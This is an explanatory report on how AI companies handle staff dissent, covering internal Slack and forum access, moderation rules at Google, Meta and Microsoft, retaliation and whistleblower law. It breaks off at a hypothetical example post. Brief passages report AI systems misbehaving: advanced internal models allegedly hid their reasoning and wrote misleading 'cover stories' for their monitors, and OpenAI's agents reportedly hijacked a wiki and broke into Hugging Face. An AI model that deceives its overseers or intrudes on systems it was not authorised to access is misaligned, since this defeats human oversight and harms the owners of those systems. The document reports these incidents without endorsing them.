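# How AI companies handle internal dissent: staff chat channels, forum moderation and claims of retaliation

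## Internal dissent at AI companies: what it is and why it matters

Internal dissent is disagreement with a company's decisions that staff express inside the company. At the firms that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, staff voice it in chat programs such as Slack, on internal forums and in meetings with executives. They argue over whether a model is safe to release, whether to sell to armed forces, what researchers may publish and how the company treats its workers. Managers join these arguments and also decide who can enter a conversation, what people may post and when it closes.

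A 2026 dispute at OpenAI is one example of internal dissent. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Staff took their objections to the global affairs team, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed its chief, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links to the group, according to an employee who spoke to the news outlet Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, reported that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had given employees a preview of the post. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi,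 2026) reported that by October Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

Staff told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. A company spokesperson called internal debate "a good thing" but said that what OpenAI sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Both may be true, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the staff pressure affected the policy.

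### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for such disputes comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Management learns more from voice, because a complaint usually includes reasons, while a resignation shows only that something is wrong. Hirschman thought that the easier it is to leave, the fewer people bother to complain. Loyalty keeps discontented members from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

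One of his examples was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, and they are also the ones who could have told the school where it was failing. Similarly, if a company's most alarmed safety researchers resign first, those who remain are the least inclined to object. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who worked on safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week in February 2026.

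But those researchers gave public warnings when they left, and leaving that way is also a kind of voice. Hirschman came to a similar view in 1993, when he wrote that the wave of emigration from East Germany in 1989 had brought the people who stayed out onto the streets. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Anthropic, where the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, according to Curi.

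The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. Top AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them in 2025 drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Few other employees can threaten to leave as credibly, so the outspokenness of top researchers is poor evidence of how free a recruiter or a contractor feels to object.

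Employment also differs from the customer relations Hirschman mostly had in mind, because a manager, unlike a shop, has authority over the person who complains. The manager may see the complaint as disloyalty, so a loyal employee may decide to say nothing.

### Retaliation, chilling effects and whistleblowing

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern or for another legally protected act. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a poor review or a transfer to dull work can also be retaliation. Disputes are usually about motive, since the employer can often give another reason. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" when it dismissed the three in October 2026, while they accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety.

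A chilling effect occurs when people keep their worries to themselves because they fear what happened, or might happen, to others who spoke up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States, treats this as a safety problem in its own right. In *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, it says it wants workers to feel free to take concerns to their managers or to the regulator, whether or not the concerns have merit. According to the NRC, the perception of retaliation is enough to discourage people from speaking up. An employer can therefore chill its staff with a fair dismissal if colleagues misread the reason. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the three former OpenAI researchers claimed that their dismissal would have this effect,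 leaving safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and the company defended its decision.

Employees also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with punishment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of AI companies' safety commitments, points to rewards that all staff share, such as a model's release or a rise in the company's market value. It adds that employees may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements when they talk to outside reviewers. Silence in a staff channel is therefore weak evidence of either fear or agreement.

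Whistleblowing is narrower than dissent. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who might act on it, whereas a dissenter may just think a lawful decision is a bad one. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Half made their first report internally, but more than 80% of the final reports went to an outside party. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases where the facts are unknown), and over 40% had worried about it.

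These figures probably overstate how often raising a concern ends badly. Beri and Baker drew their sample at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that it leans towards famous cases and contains only reports that succeeded. If a manager fixes a problem the first time an engineer mentions it, nobody puts the engineer on such a list. The shift from internal to external reporting is better supported, because earlier research that did not rely on famous cases found the same pattern.

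### What staff object to

Model safety is the subject of dissent most particular to this industry. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.

Military and government use divides staff along other lines, because some may object to how a model is used even when it works as intended. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026.

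Some disputes are about research that a company withholds or, according to its researchers, slants. In 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She objected, and within days her employment had ended. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

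Working conditions are the oldest of the four subjects and the least specific to AI. In November 2018, thousands of Google employees around the world walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Disputes do not always fit these headings. The argument over Leading the Future was about political spending, but it mattered to staff largely because of what it implied for safety rules.

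The law treats dissent differently depending on its subject. Most US employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Dissent over working conditions has the broadest protection, because federal labour law shields most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions ("concerted activity"). A safety concern is protected mainly when it amounts to a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids employers to punish. Protection depends as much on who receives the report as on what it contains. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, is quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, as saying that existing law generally protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but generally not those who go to the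 press or a private third party. An engineer who objects to a lawful military contract on moral grounds has usually reported no violation, so whistleblower law offers little protection. The same is often true of a researcher whose manager blocks a paper.

The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers many federal employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector than in the private sector, where companies build most large general-purpose models.

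A company's tolerance of a protest can depend as much on its form as on its subject. Google did not punish the thousands of employees who signed a letter against a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in 2024 it dismissed dozens after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Leading researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere criticise company strategy on social media. Curi saw OpenAI's three dismissals for alleged mishandling of sensitive information as a sign of where that tolerance ends.

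### What only insiders know

Disagreement among staff matters more to outsiders because they mostly cannot examine the same evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the more than two dozen sources for Mills's account. Some of those sources said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

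OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and it isn't possible to tell from their number how widely staff share their view. Outsiders have no good way to check either account.

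Nolan concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In the case Nolan recounts, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had discovered it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

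Outsiders are gaining some access to AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, verify its safety practices. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave METR and another research group six days of access and drew criticism for allowing so little time. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. Outside investigators still rely heavily on knowing what to ask for, and employees often know that best.

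*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the legal version of this argument. It says whistleblowing deserves more attention as a way to expose problems, because AI systems are opaque and trade secrecy and copyright can block disclosure. Current and former employees of the leading companies made a similar case in 2024, when they signed an open letter calling for "a right to warn" about advanced AI.

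The argument has limits. An engineer on one team knows only part of what the company is doing and can be wrong about the rest. The public also learns nothing from free debate among staff unless someone discloses it, which is what companies most want to prevent.

### The case for confidentiality

Managers have serious reasons for wanting to limit some of these conversations. The most familiar is protecting trade secrets. A training method loses much of its commercial value once a rival can copy it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets such details circulate freely can lose its legal claim.

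Theft is more serious when the stolen AI model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers employees and contractors who might misuse an internal model, steal it or tamper with it, for motives ranging from personal grievance and misguided ideology to espionage for a foreign state. Leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. The usual response is compartmentalisation, giving staff access only to the information their own work needs. An awkward side effect is that security teams are told to look out for people with a grievance and strong convictions, a description that also fits many sincere dissenters.

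Leaks to the press gradually damage trust within a company. Internal Slack messages about Brockman's donations became a news story, and executives who expect their frank answers to be leaked will give fewer of them. Staff can reply that colleagues leak when they no longer expect to be heard internally. Each side then has a reason to trust the other a little less, even if both are acting in good faith.

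Colleagues also quarrel on large open forums, and some of these quarrels turn into harassment. Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for harassment among co-workers if it knew or should have known about it and failed to act. A manager who leaves a hostile thread up for the sake of free debate takes a legal risk and leaves the person under attack to suffer the harm.

Finally, a company has to make decisions and act on them. Staff who lose an argument can reopen it repeatedly, and outsiders notice when a company changes its position. Unnamed sources told Curi that AI companies' shifts on regulation had frustrated policymakers in Washington, who see the companies as inconsistent. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

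These reasons support different measures. The danger of theft is a good reason to restrict who can see a model's design, but it has almost no bearing on whether staff may criticise a military contract. The duty to stop harassment justifies removing a post or disciplining its author, but closing the whole conversation needs further justification. Much of the distrust between staff and management arises when several reasons could explain a measure, and the company gives one while employees suspect another.

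An objection often starts as a message to colleagues, so it matters where staff talk and who else can read it. It also matters what rules govern those places and what reasons companies give for closing them. Employers can penalize staff who speak up through contract terms, leak investigations and dismissal, and the law determines when they may do so. Staff whose objections in chat have no effect can still turn to official reporting lines, petitions, unions or public resignation.

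## How AI companies set up staff chat, and who can read it

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Slack, which Salesforce owns, for staff chat. Google and Meta, which are older and much larger, built their own systems. The settings matter to dissenters because whoever controls them decides who can find a conversation and who can end it.

### How control of a channel works

Slack divides a company's chat into workspaces, and each workspace into channels. A large company can run several workspaces and admit different people to each. Any full member of a workspace can normally start a channel, though the workspace's owners, usually a few people in IT, can restrict who can do this. Any full member of the workspace can find a public channel, read its history and join without asking. People outside a private channel can't find it by searching, so they may not know it exists, and they can't read it until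 someone adds them.

An objection posted in a public channel reaches people who weren't looking for it, including managers. A private channel lets a small group discuss their concerns before raising them more widely, but colleagues they might have persuaded won't see the discussion.

Private channels are also less private than staff may assume. An ordinary administrator can't browse them or read direct messages in Slack, but on Slack's larger business plans a company can apply for a tool that exports all of them. On the largest plan, it can also connect outside software that copies messages for lawyers or security staff to search. Slack used to notify staff when an employer switched on these exports, but stopped in 2018.

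On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for as long as the workspace exists unless the owners set them to be deleted after a certain time. Early deletion protects an engineer who vented one evening and doesn't want it found a year later, but it also destroys the record of a warning that a manager ignored. Google's staff chat deleted messages after 24 hours when the "history" setting was off, and the company left employees to decide which conversations to save. In 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve chats it should have kept for an antitrust case.

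A company can stop a conversation in several ways. Archiving a channel closes it to new messages but leaves the old ones readable to people who already had access, while deleting the channel destroys them. A company can also lock a channel by restricting who may post, so that everyone else can only read. If a manager removes someone from a private channel, that person loses access to its history as well, but someone removed from a public channel can usually rejoin.

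Even archiving a channel can set dissenters back, because much of its value to them is its audience. If an administrator archives a channel with 2,000 followers, whoever starts a replacement has to gather those readers again, and some will hesitate to join because the company closed the last one.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's export and retention settings are not public. Most of what outsiders know about their arrangements comes from people who have worked there.

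### OpenAI's workspaces

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that everything at the company ran on Slack. He remembered receiving about ten emails in his whole time there. Senior leaders, including Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, regularly joined conversations on Slack, so staff had some chance to raise a point with them in front of colleagues.

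He also called OpenAI "a very secretive place", with "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions". The company guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. He attributed the secrecy to outside scrutiny, and said he regularly saw the press break news that OpenAI hadn't yet announced to its own staff.

French-Owen worked on Codex, a coding product, and left on good terms. He warned that there was "no single OpenAI experience", and a safety researcher may have had a different one. He didn't say who could enter which workspace, so it is unclear from his account how much of the company's internal debate any one employee could follow.

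### Tom Cunningham's parting message

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarised reporting by WIRED. Futurism's *Closed Book* paraphrases this more harshly as "propaganda arm". It isn't clear whether Cunningham sent the message on Slack.

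After Cunningham had left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on Slack that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects". Futurism quotes him as saying, "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them." He reasoned that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the results.

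The two messages don't directly contradict each other, since Kwon's position allows research on awkward subjects. But an economist who finds that AI will put people out of work may have no solution to offer. If publication has to wait for one, bad news will come out later than good news, even though nobody has banned it. Kwon could fairly answer that a company with OpenAI's influence shouldn't release alarming findings and leave everyone else to deal with them.

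Neither account identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. The team did publish some of its work. Cunningham co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to a staff page at METR, where he now works. But WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for his departure in 2024, although he still thought the company was an exciting place for many kinds of work. Even French-Owen, who was broadly positive about OpenAI's safety work, thought the company should publish more of it. The complaint that OpenAI holds research back therefore has wider support than the charge that its economists were becoming advocates.

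Cunningham had left OpenAI by the time Kwon answered, so anyone who wanted to press the point on Slack still depended on the company for a job. Employees who are leaving have less to fear from a manager, so they can be more candid in a farewell message. Others at OpenAI have done this, including the policy researcher Rosie Campbell, who posted her message on Slack in 2024 and then published it.

### Anthropic's notebook channels

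At Anthropic, every employee has a "notebook", a Slack channel that works as a personal feed. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, described the practice in a 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*. Staff post what they are thinking about, and colleagues from other teams can join and read. Avasare said he could follow researchers' notebooks and learn whatever he wanted.

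Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a notebook too, and staff use it to argue with him. Avasare told Lenny's Newsletter about an employee who disliked how Amodei had put something at an all-hands meeting. The employee said so in Amodei's channel, which "sparked a whole big debate". Avasare said the company encourages people to challenge its leaders publicly. An objection posted there reaches everyone who follows the chief executive, whereas a channel for complaints might attract only people who already agree. But the objector is named, and not everyone will want to contradict the boss in front of that audience.

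Avasare did not say whether the debate changed anything. He was also speaking as a senior employee on a podcast about his company's success, so he had little reason to dwell on arguments that went badly.

Managers can also use notebooks to spread their views. Avasare called them a way to "scale your beliefs and views" across a growing organisation. His example was his own post on why the growth team should be comfortable leaving money on the table, which new engineers read when they joined. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on company culture. Part of that time goes on answering questions in his channel. Everyone has a notebook, but a post by the chief executive will usually have more influence than a reply from a new hire.

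Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, remembers something similar from when the company had about forty people in its office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he describes a co-founder complaining on Slack that an evening of free sushi "sets the wrong tone". Vendrov found the leaders very responsive to criticism. He also doubted the company's direction but couldn't win any of the arguments, and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He was writing from memory and stresses that this was one person's experience. His account suggests that a junior employee can be free to object and still give way to colleagues who argue better, whether or not they are right.

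### Google and Meta

Google's forums developed around mailing lists. A message to a list goes to every subscriber's inbox, so shutting down the list doesn't remove messages already delivered. Staff also have Memegen, an internal site dating from 2010 where they post and vote on captioned pictures. Voting takes little effort, and a popular joke about an executive's decision gives management a rough idea of the mood among staff.

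Google staff submitted questions for the company-wide meetings, known as TGIF, through a tool called Dory and voted on the ones they most wanted answered. This made it awkward for executives to skip a hostile question with thousands of votes. In November 2019 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the meetings from weekly to monthly and limited them to products and business strategy. He cited leaks, and said that only about a quarter of staff watched in a given week, down from 80% a decade earlier. Those viewing figures support holding fewer meetings, but they don't explain why he narrowed the subjects.

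Meta's staff use Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. They post in groups, where colleagues comment and react, and a feed shows posts to people who weren't looking for them. Meta said in 2024 that it would stop selling Workplace to other companies but keep using it internally.

Many of the groups were open to the whole company, so employees could read research by unrelated teams. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal pages before she left in 2021 and gave them to regulators and the press. That October the company told staff it would make some groups on platform safety and elections private to reduce leaks. The change also shut out colleagues who had followed that work for legitimate reasons.

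### Other readers of staff chat

Managers can use AI to read staff messages for them. Avasare told Lenny's Newsletter that each week he has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, review what the people who report to him have done and suggest feedback for them. He described connecting Claude to Slack and telling it to look at everything a particular person had said in the past week. He also asks it what his own manager would think of his work. He said the results were "hit or miss", though sometimes very helpful.

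Ordinary staff need similar help to keep up. At a 2025 Salesforce conference, an Anthropic speaker called Slack the company's "central nervous system" and said Claude summarises it for people trying to follow "a thousand different channels".

An AI tool of this kind need not give anyone new permissions. OpenAI says on a help page that ChatGPT's connection to Slack covers the conversations and channels that the user can already open. But an AI model can now read forty public channels in minutes. No manager had time to do that, so an employee who grumbled in all of them used to be fairly safe from notice. Avasare was talking about coaching and about spotting teams whose plans conflict, and he did not describe using Claude to find critics. Staff who know that a manager could do so may still write more cautiously.

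Courts can also make companies disclose staff chat. In a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over internal messages, some of them from Slack, about its deletion of datasets of pirated books.

Staff chat can also reach the press, and a chief executive who writes bluntly there takes much the same risk of exposure as an employee. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote a Slack post calling OpenAI "mendacious". The post became public, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal article that quoted it.

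Intruders may also be able to read staff chat. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders had worked for the US government's cost-cutting group DOGE, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through business software supplied by other companies. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the Washington Post, lists meeting notes, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced models among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that the researchers had not reached its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its AI code, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's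 report for the Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

### Compartmentalisation and what it costs safety staff

Compartmentalisation limits what a single leak or stolen password can expose. A company gives a sensitive project a codename, keeps a list of who may know about it, and moves the discussion into private channels or a separate workspace. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used "tents" of this kind. Staff working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, were told to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in shared office space.

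Private channels cause difficulty for safety staff, who often need to see work that isn't their own. Suppose a researcher who studies deception in AI models is not on the access list for a new model. If a colleague posts about a strange training result in a private channel, she won't see it and may not know to ask, whereas on an open system she might come across the post and ask about it. A formal review before release only partly makes up for this, because the project team has made most of its decisions by then and has a large say in what the reviewers see.

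Google had a dispute of this kind over Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China. Google kept the project secret from most of its staff until the news site The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on the privacy review before leaving Google, later told The Intercept that the project's leaders had shut members of the privacy and security teams out of important meetings. Google replied that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers and that the project had never reached final review. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can consult engineers on parts of a project without letting them examine all of it.

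There is much less public evidence about whether secrecy has caused safety teams at AI companies to miss a danger. French-Owen describes restricted workspaces at OpenAI but doesn't say they hindered safety work.

One remedy is to give a few safety reviewers access to every project. They would then know more secrets than almost anyone else in the company, which would make them attractive to spies and obvious suspects after a leak. They would also have few colleagues they could check a concern with. Even so, this seems better than asking people to review work they can't see, as long as the reviewers can take a concern to someone outside the project.

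### Growth and Anthropic's stock market listing

French-Owen saw OpenAI grow from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year, and wrote that communication was among the things that break when a company grows that fast. Anthropic has grown even faster. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had 1,600 staff by the time of the 2025 Salesforce conference and more than 5,000 by November 2026. Vendrov, who joined in 2022, now describes it as a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets", though he says he has very little idea what happens there today.

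Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Neither statement is specifically about Slack.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Amodei seems to have kept up his side of the arrangement. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article from that month that describes him leading the company through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". It is less clear whether a new employee can still open almost any researcher's notebook, because Avasare described that access about seven months before the listing.

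Going public gives a company a new reason to restrict what staff can read. Insider-trading law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public doesn't have, and a notebook post about a delayed model or an unexpectedly good quarter could give thousands of shareholding colleagues such information at once. Anthropic could respond by limiting when staff may trade, moving such subjects into private channels, or both. It has not said publicly whether the listing has changed who can read its staff channels.

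## The rules for internal forums and how they are enforced

Access settings control who can read a staff forum, and forum moderation controls what people may post there. Moderation covers both the company's rules for its forums and how it enforces them. Once the company has written a rule, a colleague may report a post or software may flag it, and a moderator or the human resources department decides whether it breaks the rule. If it does, the company may remove the post or punish its author, who may be able to appeal. Each step involves someone's judgement, so two companies with identical rules can treat the same post differently.

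Google, Meta and Microsoft have the best-documented rules. Most of these cover the whole workforce, so an AI researcher at Meta has to avoid the same subjects as someone who sells advertising. Such rules may not suit a much smaller company such as Anthropic.

### Google's process, from rule to appeal

Google issued its first explicit forum rules in June 2018, when it had about 80,000 employees, according to the news site 9to5Google. The rules limited offensive language, personal attacks and discussions "disruptive to a productive work environment". Google issued fuller community guidelines in August 2019. The guidelines said that sharing ideas helps to build community, but "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" does not. A spokeswoman said Google had seen "a year of increased incivility" and that staff wanted clearer rules, the trade publication HR Dive reported.

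The word "disruptive" is vague enough that a moderator can end up judging a post by the reaction to it, since a post that fifty people answer angrily disrupts more work than one that nobody reads. The 2019 guidelines also included the line "Don't assume you have the full story" and prohibited false or misleading statements that could undermine trust in Google's products, according to Business Insider's *Google's new community guidelines tell employees not to talk politics*. This is reasonable advice because employees do get things wrong, but nobody outside a secret project such as Dragonfly could have had the full story before objecting to it.

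More precise rules can also fail. Carter Gibson, who started Google's internal community management team, described an example in a podcast interview, Assembled's *Carter Gibson Believes in Community at Google*. After some staff reported a swear word because it made them uncomfortable, the company declared it unacceptable in any context but explained the decision badly. Staff then posted the word in every way they could think of to find out where the limits were.

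In 2019 Google introduced a one-click tool that let staff flag a post as confidential, discriminatory, rude or spam, among other things. The company could see who had flagged a post, though other members of the forum couldn't. This discourages people from flagging a rival's posts out of spite, but it may also discourage a junior employee from reporting a manager, especially as Business Insider found it unclear which team would receive the reports. In 2024 Google said it would also use AI to detect violations on Memegen. Automated detection doesn't depend on who complains, but it can misread sarcasm, which is common on Memegen.

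Volunteers used to make most moderation decisions. Each of Google's thousands of mailing lists had one main moderator, an employee with a different day job, and in 2019 the company added a central team to help enforce the rules. A central team is likely to be more consistent than a volunteer, who knows the forum but may be a friend of the person who posted. But the team works for the company that staff are criticising. Gibson said his team's job was to "limit reputational harm to the company" while helping staff to feel psychologically safe, aims that conflict when a civil post embarrasses an executive.

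The 2019 guidelines allowed Google to remove whole forums, "revoke commenting, viewing, or posting privileges" or discipline the author, according to SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff. Edwards (2026), in *Inside Google’s quiet internal war against its own anti-military activist employees*, quotes an unnamed source who said Google had retired many mailing lists and its internal social network after the protests of 2018. Google had no set penalties for individuals and handled each case separately. This lets a moderator forgive a first mistake, but it also makes it easier to punish a persistent critic more harshly. Google later chose a fixed penalty for Memegen, a ban after three violations. Staff can predict this penalty, but a single wrong decision takes someone a third of the way to a ban.

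Neither Business Insider's account of the 2019 process nor CNBC's *Google curbs politics discussion among employees on U.S. Election Day* (2024) mentions a formal appeal, though CNBC describes an employee who complained about a removal in a post. EU law requires public platforms such as YouTube and Facebook to tell users why their posts were removed and give them a way to contest the decision. These rules generally don't cover a company's closed staff forums, so a YouTube user can have a clearer right of appeal than a Google engineer has on Memegen.

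### Memegen's votes and its ban on politics

A company can also influence debate by changing a forum's features. In February 2024 Google began work on removing the thumbs-down button from Memegen, an internal message board, and hiding the figures that showed how popular a post was. Staff had been arguing there about the war in Gaza and voting down posts they disagreed with, which made those posts harder to find. Moderators called coordinated down-votes a "bullying tactic" and said complaints had risen dramatically in late 2023, according to The New York Times' *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*. Google said that the button made people feel bad and that the figures made the site too competitive. More than 8,000 employees liked a colleague's post saying that the changes would "kill Memegen" and that this was "of course, the point".

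Removing the thumbs-down button would help dissenters in a minority, because a hostile group couldn't use it to bury their views. Hiding the figures would hurt dissenters whose complaint is widely shared, because an executive can more easily dismiss a sarcastic picture if its 8,000 likes are hidden.

Google's rules on content also became stricter. In April 2024, a day after the company dismissed 28 people over a sit-in, Sundar Pichai told staff that work was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", Fortune (2024) reported. In September Google banned "personal political opinions" from Memegen. The ban covered national policy and international affairs, including news shared about them without comment. Political debates had driven the "vast majority" of removals, according to a company document that CNBC saw. Some employees made fun of the ban, and on the day of the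 US election one proposed making it a holiday to give the moderators a break. A spokesperson told Business Insider that employees had asked for changes to moderation and found political topics distracting.

### Meta's list of banned subjects

Meta has relied more on banning specific topics. From 2019 it barred staff from posting "opinions or debates about abortion being right or wrong" on Workplace, according to *Facebook parent Meta reiterates ban on abortion discussion at work*, an article posted by Rep. Greg Steube's office. The company reminded staff of the rule in May 2022, when the Supreme Court was preparing to let states ban abortion. Janelle Gale, a vice president of human resources, called abortion "the most divisive and reported topic" on Workplace and said discussing it increased the risk that people would see Meta as a hostile work environment.

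Meta lengthened the list that December in new "community engagement expectations". Robison (2022), in *Meta bans staff from discussing ‘very disruptive’ topics*, reported that it now included vaccine efficacy, pending legislation, elections, political movements and gun rights. The rules exempted people whose jobs required them to discuss these subjects and did not cover employees' posts on outside social media. Lori Goler, the head of people, said Meta had chosen the subjects because they had been very disruptive in the past. She acknowledged a trade-off, writing that the company would "no longer allow for every type of expression at work".

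A list of restricted subjects is easier to apply than a word like "disruptive", and staff can check it before they post. But a subject can be both politically divisive and part of the company's business. "Pending legislation", for example, would include a bill on AI safety. The rule, if read strictly, would stop a Meta researcher from arguing on Workplace that the company should support such a bill, unless her job involved policy. OpenAI staff say this kind of argument helped change their company's position on regulation.

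Meta's expectations also limit what staff may say about people. In January 2025 employees used Workplace to criticise the appointment of Dana White, head of the mixed-martial-arts company UFC, to Meta's board. Meta removed some comments that referred to domestic abuse allegations against him, according to HR Brew (2025). A member of the employee relations team reminded staff that "criticizing, or antagonizing our colleagues or Board members" was against the rules, and said the aim was a respectful workplace. Unlike Google's guidelines, which prohibited trolling and name-calling, this wording covers criticism itself. Taken literally, it would stop employees from questioning whether a board member is fit to oversee the company.

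### Microsoft's email filter

In May 2025 Microsoft employees noticed that emails containing certain words were arriving hours late or not at all. According to test messages that employees shared with The Intercept (2025), the words included "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" and "genocide". Staff had been protesting the company's contracts with the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a protest group named after Microsoft's cloud service, said that neither "Israel" nor the misspelling "P4lestine" triggered a block (Warren, 2025, *Microsoft blocks emails that contain 'Palestine' after employee protests*).

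Microsoft confirmed that it had taken measures against "politically focused emails", which it said had gone to tens of thousands of employees over the previous few days. Frank Shaw, a spokesperson, said that mass emails about "any topic not related to work" were inappropriate (The Express Tribune, 2025). He said the company already had a forum for employees who had opted in to political issues.

A company has good reason to stop unwanted messages to tens of thousands of people, and Microsoft could have stopped mass mailings on any subject by limiting how many people an employee may email at once. Warren reported that the filter affected emails to recipients both inside and outside the company, so it could catch an ordinary message to one customer that mentioned "Gaza". Microsoft may have chosen the filtered words because they appeared in the emails it wanted to stop. Even so, if the protest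 group's tests were right, the filter caught words that critics of Israel often use but not the word "Israel".

### One post under three kinds of rule

These companies have tried banning certain subjects, banning certain ways of speaking, and moving contested subjects into spaces that people choose to join. To compare these approaches, suppose an engineer posts this in the channel for an image-recognition model: "I hear we're selling this to the air force. I don't think we should. Who approved the contract?"

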